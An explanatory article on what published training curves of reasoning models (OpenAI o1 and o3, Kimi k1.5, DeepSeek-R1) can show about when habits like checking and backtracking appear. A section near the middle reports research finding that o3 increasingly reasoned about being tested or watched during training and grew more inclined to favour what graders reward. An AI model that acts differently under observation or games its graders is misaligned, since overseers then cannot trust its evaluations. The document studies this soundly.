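# Published training curves of reasoning models: what OpenAI o1, Kimi k1.5 and Qwen reports show about when reasoning behaviours appear

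## What a reasoning model's training curve records

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek followed. All four companies have published training curves, which plot accuracy, and sometimes response length, as training proceeds. The accuracy curves mostly rise. By the end of training, the models' chains of thought also show what look like good working habits, such as checking a result or backtracking, which means dropping one approach and trying another. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) pairs a rising accuracy plot for o1 with the statement that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". This raises the question of when in training the model began to check its work.

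The plot is an aggregate curve, where each point is an average over many problems and responses. Whether such a curve can show when a behaviour appeared depends on how training works and on what the developer plotted on each axis.

### The training loop

The curves cover a stage of training called reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to each problem in a batch, with enough randomness that the responses differ. A program then compares each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code against tests, and rewards the correct responses. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the process repeats with the adjusted model. Every so often, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and evaluates it on a benchmark.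 Each score is one point on the accuracy curve.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives concrete settings: 32 questions with 16 responses each, so 512 responses for every update of the weights. Its algorithm scores each response against the others written for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

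Here r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i, its "advantage", sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

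The update favours the whole text of a response that reached the right answer, including any false starts, lucky guesses and checks. If responses that contain checks succeed more often than those that don't, checks will become more common without anyone having to label or count them. The training loop therefore leaves no record of when this happened, unless the developer keeps the responses and someone reads them.

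Developers also set a length cap, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) allowed in a response during training. The system cuts off longer responses, usually before the model has given an answer.

The model that RL starts from matters a good deal for dating when a behaviour appeared. A base model has only been trained to predict text, with no instruction tuning or RL. Applying RL directly to a base model is called zero RL, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. The alternative is a cold start, a round of supervised training on example chains of thought before RL begins. DeepSeek collected thousands of these examples for its main R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* states a preference for reasoning that included reflection and verification. A model trained on such examples has been exposed to checking before the first point of its RL curve, so the curve starts too late to show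 where the habit came from.

### Steps, iterations and compute

The horizontal axis shows one of three quantities: training steps, iterations or train-time compute. A training step here means one update of the model's weights. An iteration is one pass through the loop and may contain several steps. Train-time compute is the computation used in training, here only in the RL stage, and is often measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour).

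Reports use "step" and "iteration" inconsistently. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is a single update on 512 responses. The model writes 8,192 responses per round, and the system splits them into 16 batches, so each round supplies 16 steps. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and two universities, also has 8,192 responses and 16 updates per round. Its main plot counts single updates, but its pseudocode calls the whole round a "step" and each update an "iteration". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses 8,192 responses per round but counts the round as one step. Two hundred steps therefore use about 1.6 million responses in that paper, compared with about 100,000 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

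Even with an agreed definition of a step, the number of steps is a poor measure of compute, because responses tend to get longer as training goes on. If each step uses 512 responses, the model writes about 0.5 million tokens per step when responses are 1,000 tokens long, and about 5 million when they are 10,000 tokens long. The later step uses at least ten times as much compute, but both steps have the same width on a plot against steps.

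In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps where mean length climbs steadily from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the model has written only about 30% of its total tokens by step 500. A jump in accuracy at that point would appear halfway along a step axis but less than a third of the way along a linear compute axis. A logarithmic compute axis, which OpenAI used for o1, distorts in the other direction. It gives each doubling of compute equal width, so the second half of this run would fit into less than two doublings. "Early", "late" and "sudden" therefore mean little unless the reader knows which axis they refer to. Step and compute axes are both still in use. Cheng and colleagues fit their own curves to cumulative GPU-hours, and note that Meta's 2026 results for its Muse Spark model are plotted against RL steps.

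### Accuracy, reward and length

The vertical axis is usually pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct, which developers normally estimate from many attempts per problem. Pass@1 is a fair summary of how good a checkpoint is, but it doesn't show how gains are spread across problems. A model that learned problems one at a time, going from never solving each one to always solving it within a few training steps, could produce the same gradual rise as a model that improved slightly on every problem at once.

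Majority vote is a different measure, in which the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer is scored. It usually gives a higher score than pass@1 because wrong answers tend to scatter while right ones agree. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% on one mathematics exam by pass@1 and 83% by a vote over 64 responses. The two measures can also change at different times. If a model is right 40% of the time on some problem and its wrong answers are widely scattered, the vote already gets that problem right. If the model then improves to 80%, pass@1 rises a lot but the vote score hardly changes.

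Some plots show training reward, the average reward on the problems the model is currently training on. What this measures depends on the recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight, so a rise may partly reflect the model learning to format its responses. *DAPO* discards problems on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because they produce no update. Any average taken over the remaining batch therefore leaves out the problems the model has mastered. *DAPO* also subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 as a response goes from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5 instead of 1.

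Response length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought and answer together, and the plots show its mean. The mean could double from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens because every response doubled, or because one response in ten grew to 11,000 tokens while the rest stayed the same. The extra text is not necessarily checking, since *DAPO* often found gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses from its own runs. Length and accuracy curves in the same report may also come from different sets of questions. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, measures accuracy on a competition exam and length on the training problems.

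### How much of a wiggle is noise

That exam is AIME 2024, the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. It is the most common benchmark in these curves. It has 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s from one attempt at each of n problems as √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 50% on 30 problems this is 9.1 points, and a 95% interval stretches about 18 points either way. The variance behind that figure has two parts:

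Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

where x is the model's chance of solving a given problem and σ² is the variance of a single attempt at it. The first part comes from which problems happened to be on the exam, the second from the model's luck on each attempt. Giving the model K attempts per problem divides the second part by K and does nothing to the first.

Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two parts of the variance are then 1/12 and 1/6, so repeated sampling can remove at most two thirds of the total. On AIME, that reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best. The table applies the same assumption to the numbers of attempts that developers use. It also shows the spread that *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on an open mathematics and coding model, measured on AIME 2024.

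| Attempts per problem | Luck of the attempts, calculated (points) | Spread measured in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (points) | Luck plus choice of problems, calculated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | – | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The measured spreads are close to the calculated ones, so the assumption seems good enough for rough work. Scores from single runs vary as much as the first row suggests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. *DAPO* averages 32 runs on AIME, and *DeepSeek-R1* averages 64.

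The relevant column depends on the claim. If the claim is that one checkpoint does better than an earlier one on these 30 problems, only random variation between attempts matters, and with 64 attempts a gain of four or five points is probably real. If the claim is that the model has become better at competition mathematics, the choice of problems matters too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve cannot show this second kind of noise, because every checkpoint is tested on the same problems. The height of even a smooth curve may therefore depend partly on which problems were chosen.

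Wang also shows that the choice of problems can matter much less when comparing two closely related models on the same questions. In one pair of training runs on a 500-task software benchmark, the choice of problems contributed about a sixth as much error as random variation between attempts. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, this averaging also spreads any rise across five checkpoints, which makes it harder to tell when the rise happened.

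Sampling more from a checkpoint also cannot show whether a second training run would have followed the same path. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates evaluation seeds, which determine what one fixed checkpoint writes, from training seeds, which index independently trained checkpoints. Error bars over evaluation seeds don't measure variation between training runs. If a developer trained only once and accuracy jumped at step 5,000, another run might have jumped at step 3,000 or not at all.

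### What it means for a behaviour to appear

Even if the developer saved the responses and a researcher searched them for checks, "checking appeared at step N" could mean at least three different things.

A behaviour's appearance could mean its first occurrence, the earliest point at which any response contains a check. That date depends heavily on how many responses one reads. If one response in 10,000 contains a check, a batch of 512 has only about a 5% chance of including one. A researcher who reads all 512 and finds none can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. The first occurrence may also predate RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested checkpoints of models still in their initial text-prediction training. When a partly trained OLMo-2 model was given its own faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait", it wrote that it thought it had got the problem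 wrong. The prompt helped elicit this response, so the result shows that the model could check its work when prompted, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Even so, it is risky to infer from a curve that begins with RL that RL created the behaviour.

The second meaning is spread, where checks go from rare to present in most responses. The usual evidence is a count of reflective words such as "wait" or "check". *SRPO* (2025) tracks groups of phrases for rechecking and similar moves, and finds them scarce early in RL and gradually more frequent later. Dating a gradual rise requires choosing a threshold. The total also doesn't show how many responses contain the words. A thousand uses of "wait" in 512 responses might be two in nearly every response or fifty in each of twenty, and only the first is spread. The total can also rise because responses get longer. And a model can write "let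 me check" without checking anything, which is why *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had another language model, GPT-4o, read the responses against definitions. To count as backtracking, the reasoning model must identify an error and explicitly revise its method. To count as verification, it must check intermediate results systematically.

Most readers probably care about a third question, whether checks contribute to correct answers. The phrase "learns to correct its mistakes" suggests that they do, but this is the hardest of the three to establish. One approach is to compare the first candidate answer in each response with the final one. If 60% of first answers are right and 62% of final answers are, everything the model wrote in between raised accuracy by a net two points. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied reflection in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that it mostly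 confirmed an answer the model already had, and that the gains in accuracy came from better first answers.

Still, the same study found that training on examples rich in reflection raised accuracy by making first answers right more often. Reflection might therefore help a model get better at mathematics even if it rarely corrects the answer it appears in, and counting only corrected answers would miss that benefit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work arguing that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing and other work calling it largely superficial.

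## OpenAI o1 and o3: accuracy against unlabelled training compute

OpenAI published a figure with o1 in September 2024 that has two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, measured as pass@1, against compute. The left panel shows training compute, and the right panel shows test-time compute, which the model uses to answer questions. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no units or numbers. Accuracy rises with compute in both panels, and the caption describes the improvement as smooth.

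Readers outside OpenAI can't recover absolute amounts of compute from the unlabelled axis, but they can estimate the range. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reads the training panel as showing accuracy rising from about 33% to about 66% while compute grows a hundredfold. OpenAI released a version of the plot in 2025 with relative compute values on the axis, which confirm the hundredfold range. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore raised accuracy by 16 or 17 percentage points.

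The near-straight line reveals little about what the model was doing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares the test-time panel with results from a much cruder method, which runs a model many times on each problem and keeps the best answer. Those results also look roughly straight between 20% and 80% accuracy, so the shape alone can't distinguish o1's method from brute force, though the author guesses that o1 does better. I would be at least as cautious about the training panel, where a straight climb could come from better first attempts, more checking, or both.

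The announcement's appendix gives AIME 2024 pass@1 scores for three models: 9.3% for GPT-4o (OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model), 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1. (The main text gives 12% for GPT-4o, and the difference is not explained.) The o1 score is apparently not on the training curve, where the highest dot is at about 66%, so the three scores can't be assumed to be the curve's start, middle and end. OpenAI used the maximal test-time compute setting for its o1 evaluations unless it specified otherwise, and may have used a lower one for the training dots.

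Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, matched o1-preview's score to the plot and concluded that o1-preview was a substantially scaled-down o1. On a straight line from the first dot (33%) to the last (66%), o1-preview's score of 44.6% falls at about five times the compute of the first dot and a twentieth of the compute of the last. That would be a useful reference point if o1-preview came from the same run and OpenAI tested it in the same way, but the announcement doesn't confirm either.

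### What is missing from the plot

The training panel on the left has no matching curve for response length. In the right panel, Ord reads a rise in accuracy from roughly 20% to 80% as test-time compute grows a hundredfold. If o1 wrote longer chains of thought later in training, some of the rise in the left panel comes from that extra length. A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that length could account for a large share. Ord found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, did only slightly better than its likely parent at an equal number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains about 30 times as long.

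OpenAI didn't give a step count either, so two dots might be fifty weight updates apart or five thousand. It also didn't say how many attempts are behind each dot, so a reader can't tell how noisy the scores are.

The starting model is also unknown. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the plot cannot show the model before any RL. Lambert guessed that o1's behaviour began very close to GPT-4o's, and that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write out long reasoning paths as initial training data. If he was right about the annotators, o1 had a cold start and may have been checking its work before the first plotted point. If there was no cold start and the model began at GPT-4o's level, it gained more than 20 points before the first plotted point, and the plot does not show any habits it picked up during that gain.

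The dots could be successive checkpoints of one run or the final scores of several runs of different sizes. If they are checkpoints, a habit that is absent at one dot and common at the next arose between them. If they are separate runs, the larger run may have developed the habit very early, after using less compute than the smaller run used in total.

### An undated list of habits

Below the plot in the announcement, OpenAI writes that o1 learns through RL to correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one isn't working. OpenAI doesn't state when in training these habits appeared, or in what order. The example chains of thought all come from o1-preview, so readers can't compare them with those of an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI also hid the raw chains from users and showed a model-written summary instead, so outsiders couldn't count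 how often even the released versions checked their work. OpenAI repeated much the same list in its safety documentation for o3, again without stating when the habits appeared.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that the team had just trained a model with the new method, along with "a bunch of fixes and changes", and it beat all their earlier attempts on mathematics tests. When they read its chains of thought, they saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and step back to look for another path. They called this backtracking, and Lightman had been waiting a long time to see a language model do it. Brown put more emphasis on length, saying that once the model could think for longer, it developed backtracking and self-correction "almost emergently".

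This is good evidence that the team noticed backtracking in one particular model, but weaker evidence about when backtracking began. That model differed from earlier systems in several ways, so the backtracking could have come from more RL, room for longer responses or one of the fixes. Earlier models may also have backtracked occasionally in responses that nobody read. The researchers found the behaviour by reading responses after the score prompted them to look.

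### How finely a logarithmic axis can date a behaviour

Suppose that OpenAI had kept the responses behind every dot, and that someone had labelled each case of backtracking. The date would still be no finer than the gap between dots. If the dots are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, with k of them per factor of ten, each has 10^(1/k) times the compute of the one before. The last interval then covers this share of all the compute:

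share = 1 − 10^(−1/k)

With two dots per factor of ten, each dot marks √10, or about 3.16, times the compute of the one before. The second-to-last dot therefore falls at 32% of the run's compute, and the last interval covers the other 68%. If a behaviour is absent at the second-to-last dot and present at the last, the plot shows only that it arose somewhere in that 68%. The last interval would cover 37% of the compute with five dots per factor of ten, 21% with ten, and just under 5% with 45.

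The table uses the two-dot spacing over a hundredfold range, with an assumed straight climb from 33% to 66%, as in Ord's reading. The spacing is illustrative, since the real dots may be closer together or unevenly spaced.

| Interval, as a share of final compute | Compute spent in the interval | Rise in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3.2% | 2.2% | about 8 |
| 3.2% to 10% | 6.8% | about 8 |
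| 10% to 32% | 21.6% | about 8 |
| 32% to 100% | 68.4% | about 8 |

All four intervals have the same width on the page and the same rise in accuracy, but the last contains about 30 times as much training as the first. Early behaviours can therefore be dated more precisely than late ones. A behaviour that arose in the first interval could be dated to within about 2% of the run.

The last interval covers a smaller share of the run when measured in steps instead of compute. In the previous section's hypothetical 1,000-step run with steadily lengthening responses, it begins at about step 520, so it still covers nearly half the steps. It could also contain a great deal of generated text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage required about 2 trillion generated tokens. In a run of that size, the last interval would contain about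 1.4 trillion of them.

Because of the same spacing, the plot can't show whether accuracy rose smoothly between points. If accuracy stayed flat for most of an interval and then rose 8 points in a short burst, the plot would show the same two dots as if it had risen steadily. Only more checkpoints would distinguish the two cases.

### The o3 graph

When OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, its livestream included a graph of AIME scores for both o1 and o3 on one compute axis. Epoch AI reads the graph as showing that the final o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. The earliest o1 point already scores around 25%, with about four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. Ord similarly reads accuracy as rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. The o1 points cover the first three factors of ten and the o3 points cover the fourth. Accuracy rises by 15 or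 16 percentage points per factor of ten, close to the slope in the original panel, although Ord notes that the graph uses a different version of AIME.

The presenters did not explain the axis beyond what was on the screen, so Epoch AI had to work out which compute it measures. If it were total compute, including the initial text-prediction training, the first o1 point would be a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total. Ord uses a figure of around 10^25 operations for the initial training of current models, and a ten-thousandth of that is 10^21. Epoch AI thinks a model trained on so little would probably score nowhere near 25% on AIME. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with badly incomplete initial training, which would be strange. If the axis measures only RL compute, every point can start from a fully pretrained model, and the early score is not surprising.

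OpenAI's other statements fit this reading. Its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), mentions "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in a passage about scaling up RL. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3's improvement over o1 to larger-scale RL. I think Epoch AI is very likely right about the axis.

Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI counts training compute for reasoning models. It is also unknown what the absolute scale is, and whether the early o1 points are checkpoints of the full-sized model or separate runs of a smaller one. OpenAI may have trained o3 onwards from o1 or started again from another model, in which case the line joins two training histories. The launch post describes a tenfold increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If the o3 points used that longer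 reasoning, it accounts for part of their accuracy.

The left end of the graph is the most informative about when behaviours appeared. If o3 used ten times o1's RL compute, the model at the first dot, four orders of magnitude below o3, had used only a thousandth of o1's eventual RL compute, yet it scored about 25%. GPT-4o scored 9.3% or 12% on the 2024 exam. Although the exams differ, the gap suggests that something substantial had already changed by the first dot. The cause could be a cold start, a stronger starting model or very fast early learning. In any of these cases, checking and backtracking could have been present, at least occasionally, from that dot onwards.

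The graph is much coarser at its right end. The o1 points span three quarters of its width but only a tenth of its compute, so the last quarter covers the other nine tenths. If o3's training continued from o1's, any behaviour new to o3 would have to appear in that last quarter.

### Strategies that "emerged" in o3

Two months before the launch, OpenAI described early versions of o3 in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The main text has one plot of accuracy against RL compute, again shown alongside test-time compute for competition mathematics. The programming results compare a few models. On Codeforces, a website that hosts and rates competitive programmers, GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1,258, o1 1,673 and an early o3 checkpoint 2,724. The ratings rise with the amount of RL, but without compute values they only rank the models.

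The paper goes further than the o1 announcement on behaviour, though. It describes complex reasoning strategies that "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". For example, when a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, brute-force program that is slow but easy to get right. It then checks its solution by running both programs and comparing the results. In the case the paper prints, o3 tested its fast solution on random strings of one to four letters and found no mismatches.

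"Emerged" here contrasts with the selection system that OpenAI's engineers built for o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra RL on programming that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. They sampled 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, ran them on 256 generated inputs, grouped the programs whose outputs matched, and used a scoring system to choose 50 to submit. With this selection system, o1-ioi scored 213 points. A later o3 checkpoint scored 395.64 on the same problems, also with 50 submissions, which OpenAI chose simply by taking the responses that had used the most test-time compute.

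So nobody had to program the brute-force comparison into the system that surrounded o3 at test time. This doesn't show whether o3 had seen similar checks in its training data, or when it started writing them. The paper gives no rate beyond the word "often". OpenAI had already trained o1 to do simpler checks, running its own code to see whether it compiled and passed the supplied tests. The paper doesn't make clear whether o1 ever wrote brute-force comparisons. They could have been new in o3, or o1 could have written them occasionally before further RL made them common.

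### Behaviours measured at successive checkpoints

OpenAI later published how often o3 reasoned about being graded or overseen at different RL checkpoints, though it did not publish such rates for mathematical checking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), on the company's alignment research blog, examined part of o3's RL training, before any safety training, and counted only reasoning that went beyond what the task mentioned. On tests of whether the model behaves well under temptation, the share of responses in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

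In one test environment, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. Neither an accuracy curve nor a length curve would have shown this change. Word counts could also have been misleading, because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever was judging it, and the meaning of the same word shifted between checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to spot these terms.

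When asked directly, later checkpoints were not significantly better at telling real tasks from tests, which suggests that the model had become more inclined to raise the possibility of a test but no better at recognising one. Similarly, a rising rate of backtracking could mean that RL taught the model how to abandon a bad approach, or only that it made the model do so more often.

Written reasoning is a limited measure even with good labels. Between a late RL checkpoint and the released o3, the share of responses in that environment with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

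One way round this is to intervene and see whether the model's actions change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did so at several checkpoints of an o3 RL run. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

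grader gap = rate(grader favours the style) − rate(grader favours the alternative)

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues found that this gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the equivalent gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and near zero. A comparable test for checking would, at each checkpoint, prevent the model from checking its work and record how much accuracy it lost.

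## Kimi k1.5: accuracy and response length over 150 iterations

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot AI's January 2025 report on its reasoning model of that name, plots accuracy and response length together in twelve panels, over about 150 iterations of RL. OpenAI's figures don't show response length. One panel covers AIME 2024 and another covers MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems. The horizontal axis is linear and numbered, so readers can see roughly at which iteration a change occurs.

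Accuracy and response length rise together, and length rises more steeply on the harder benchmarks. Du and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write more elaborate solutions to complex problems. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from longer starting lengths. If training tripled the length of every response, a benchmark that started at 1,000 tokens would gain 2,000, and one that started at 4,000 would gain 8,000. The second line would be four times as steep for the same proportional change. The panels also combine correct and wrong responses, so some of the extra tokens on AIME could come from long attempts that failed.

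Besides the mean, the panels show the 95th percentile of response length as a shaded area. In the first section's example of a mean that doubled to 2,000 tokens, the 95th percentile would be about 2,000 if every response had doubled and 11,000 if only one in ten had grown. But if one response in thirty grew to 31,000 tokens and the rest stayed at 1,000, the mean would still double to 2,000 and the 95th percentile would not change.

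Du and colleagues don't give the number of responses or weight updates per iteration for this run, so nobody outside the company can convert iteration 60 into training steps or compute.

### A much smaller model than k1.5

The training curves come from an internal model, so the 77.5% that Moonshot AI's released k1.5 model scored on AIME is not the end of the AIME curve. Du and colleagues describe the internal model in the caption as much smaller than k1.5, and in the main text they call it "mid-sized" in one sentence and "small" in the next. They give no parameter count for either model. They trained the smaller model on mathematics problems, while k1.5's training included programming and images.

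For the Kimi k1.5 report, Du and colleagues trained two models of different sizes on the same data and recorded accuracy and mean response length at every checkpoint. The larger model was more accurate at first. The smaller one reached comparable accuracy by writing longer chains of thought, but the larger one generally needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy.

The panels are good evidence that accuracy and length can rise together under Moonshot AI's method, but they are not a record of k1.5's own training. The released k1.5 may have had a flatter length curve or reached the same accuracy sooner. Using a mean-length threshold to date the start of "long reasoning" could therefore give different dates for two models with the same accuracy.

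### What the model had learned before iteration 0

Du and colleagues gave the model a cold start. They used prompt engineering to produce long chains of thought for problems from their RL set, verified the reasoning paths, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the results. They designed this small dataset to contain four habits:

- planning, or setting out the steps before carrying them out;
- evaluation, or assessing intermediate steps critically;
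- reflection, or reconsidering and refining an approach;
- exploration, or considering alternative solutions.

Evaluation is close to what other reports call checking, and reflection and exploration together cover most of what they call backtracking. The model had already been trained in these behaviours before the first plotted point, so the curves cannot show them first appearing.

The accuracy and length curves also can't show whether RL made the behaviours more common, because Du and colleagues don't report how often they occurred at any iteration. The curves could look the same whether the share of responses containing reflection rose from 30% at iteration 0 to 90% at iteration 150, or stayed at 90% throughout while the model used its extra tokens to write out more of its algebra.

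In their introduction, Du and colleagues write that the learned chains of thought show planning, reflection and correction, and they connect this to the longer context used in RL. The list is very similar to the one for the cold-start data. It may well describe the trained model accurately, but it doesn't show what RL added beyond what the model had already learned from the cold-start examples.

Du and colleagues explain how RL could have strengthened these habits. They deliberately trained without a value function, a second model that many RL systems use to estimate how promising a partly written response is. An accurate value function would mark down a flawed step immediately. If only the final answer counts, a response that takes a flawed step, recovers and gets the right answer earns the full reward, and the model can learn from the whole process of trial and error.

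This mechanism seems plausible, but a response that recovers from a mistake earns only the same reward as one that makes no mistake. Recovery would spread mainly on problems where the model often goes wrong at first, because responses that recover make up a large share of the correct ones there. The twelve panels don't test this, since they don't show how many correct responses included a recovery.

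Du and colleagues asked a model to guess answers to the training problems without any chain of thought, and removed those it got right within eight attempts. They also left out multiple-choice and true/false questions. As a result, fewer rewards probably went to lucky guesses, which makes it more likely that a rise in accuracy reflects better reasoning of some kind.

### What controls response length

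The length of a response depends on the training system as well as on what the model has learned. Du and colleagues describe several parts of their system that affect response length.

Kimi k1.5's training system uses partial rollouts, which spread one long response over several iterations. If a response exceeds the token budget for an iteration, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next, so that a few very long responses don't hold up the others. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, for example, a response of 20,000 tokens would take three iterations. This makes long responses practical, but it also makes it slightly harder to tell when a behaviour first appeared. The model's weights change between iterations, so a response that finishes at iteration 50 could contain a backtrack generated at iteration 48. The system can also detect repeated text, stop the response early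 and apply a penalty, which would remove one source of useless length.

Another is the context length, which limits how long a response can get. The final k1.5 run went up to 128,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues report that accuracy on hard benchmarks kept improving. A lower limit would affect both curves. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a response that needed 20,000 would count as 16,000 in the length average and usually as wrong in the accuracy average. If the developers raised the limit during training, length and accuracy could both jump without any change in how the model reasons.

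The third is a length reward. Du and colleagues saw response length increase considerably during RL, and although this improved accuracy, they considered it "overthinking" and wanted to limit the cost. For each problem, they compare a response's length with the shortest and longest responses in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct response receives λ as its length reward. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise. If all the responses have the same length, every length reward is zero. The table shows the calculation for an invented group of four responses.

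| Response | Length (tokens) | Answer | λ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | correct | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| B | 4,000 | wrong | +0.25 | 0 |
| C | 8,000 | correct | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 10,000 | wrong | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The system multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward for correctness. With a weight of 0.2 (chosen here for illustration), the four totals are 1.10, 0, 0.95 and −0.10. Responses A and C are both correct, but training now favours A. If C was longer because the model checked its answer and found nothing wrong, the length reward discourages that check. It also discourages the kind of recovery described above, since a response that contains a mistake and its correction is usually longer than one without the mistake.

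The effect is strongest on easy problems. When every response in a group is correct, only the length reward distinguishes between them, and it favours the shorter ones. On a harder problem with a mix of right and wrong answers, correctness matters more. A length reward could therefore hold down length on easy benchmarks while letting it grow on hard ones, which is the pattern in the panels. It would still limit length somewhat on hard problems, because it also penalises long wrong answers, which are more common there.

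Du and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the length reward could slow training at the beginning, so they proposed training without it at first and then applying it at a constant weight for the rest of the run. Once the reward is switched on, response length might level off or fall for reasons unrelated to how much length helps the model solve problems.

The report doesn't specify which of these choices applied to the plotted run. Du and colleagues link the 128,000-token context to the final k1.5 run, not the plotted one, and describe partial rollouts and the length reward as parts of their general method. They don't give a length cap for the smaller model or the iteration at which its length reward began. If the length reward was on, responses grew despite pressure to shorten them, which would suggest that the extra text helped the model answer correctly. If it was off, nothing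 penalised longer responses, and more of the text could be padding.

### What the slope against length measures

Du and colleagues also plot accuracy against response length, with a fitted line for each benchmark, and describe the correlation as strong. The line for AIME 2024 has a slope of 3.40 × 10⁻⁵ per token. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, so an extra 10,000 tokens corresponds to an increase of 34 percentage points.

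That number is easy to misread as the benefit of letting the model write 10,000 more tokens. The points are apparently checkpoints from training, and both quantities rise as training goes on, so the slope combines the effect of length with everything else the model learned:

slope = (gain from longer responses + gain from everything else) / increase in length

If an early checkpoint scored 30% with responses of 4,000 tokens and a late one scored 64% with responses of 14,000, the line between them would have the same slope as the AIME fit. If the late checkpoint still scored 50% when limited to 4,000 tokens, 20 of the 34 points gained would have come from better use of the same length and 14 from the additional tokens. If it scored 64% even with the limit, the additional tokens would have contributed nothing, but the slope would be the same. Accuracy would also have a positive slope against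 other quantities that rise during training, such as the total electricity used.

The linear trend can't extend very far, because at 34 points per 10,000 tokens, accuracy would go from 0 to 100% in about 29,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the context length of the final k1.5 run.

Separating the two effects requires changing response length while keeping the checkpoint fixed, or at least comparing models at equal length, as Ord did with Claude Sonnet 3.7, where longer chains accounted for most of the advantage. By contrast, a model in the k1.5 report kept much of its skill after its responses became much shorter. Du and colleagues further trained a long-reasoning model with the length reward and a much lower limit on response length, and it scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of only 3,272 tokens. This score can't be placed on the fitted line because the model was different from the one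 in the panels and had already been through the long-reasoning stage.

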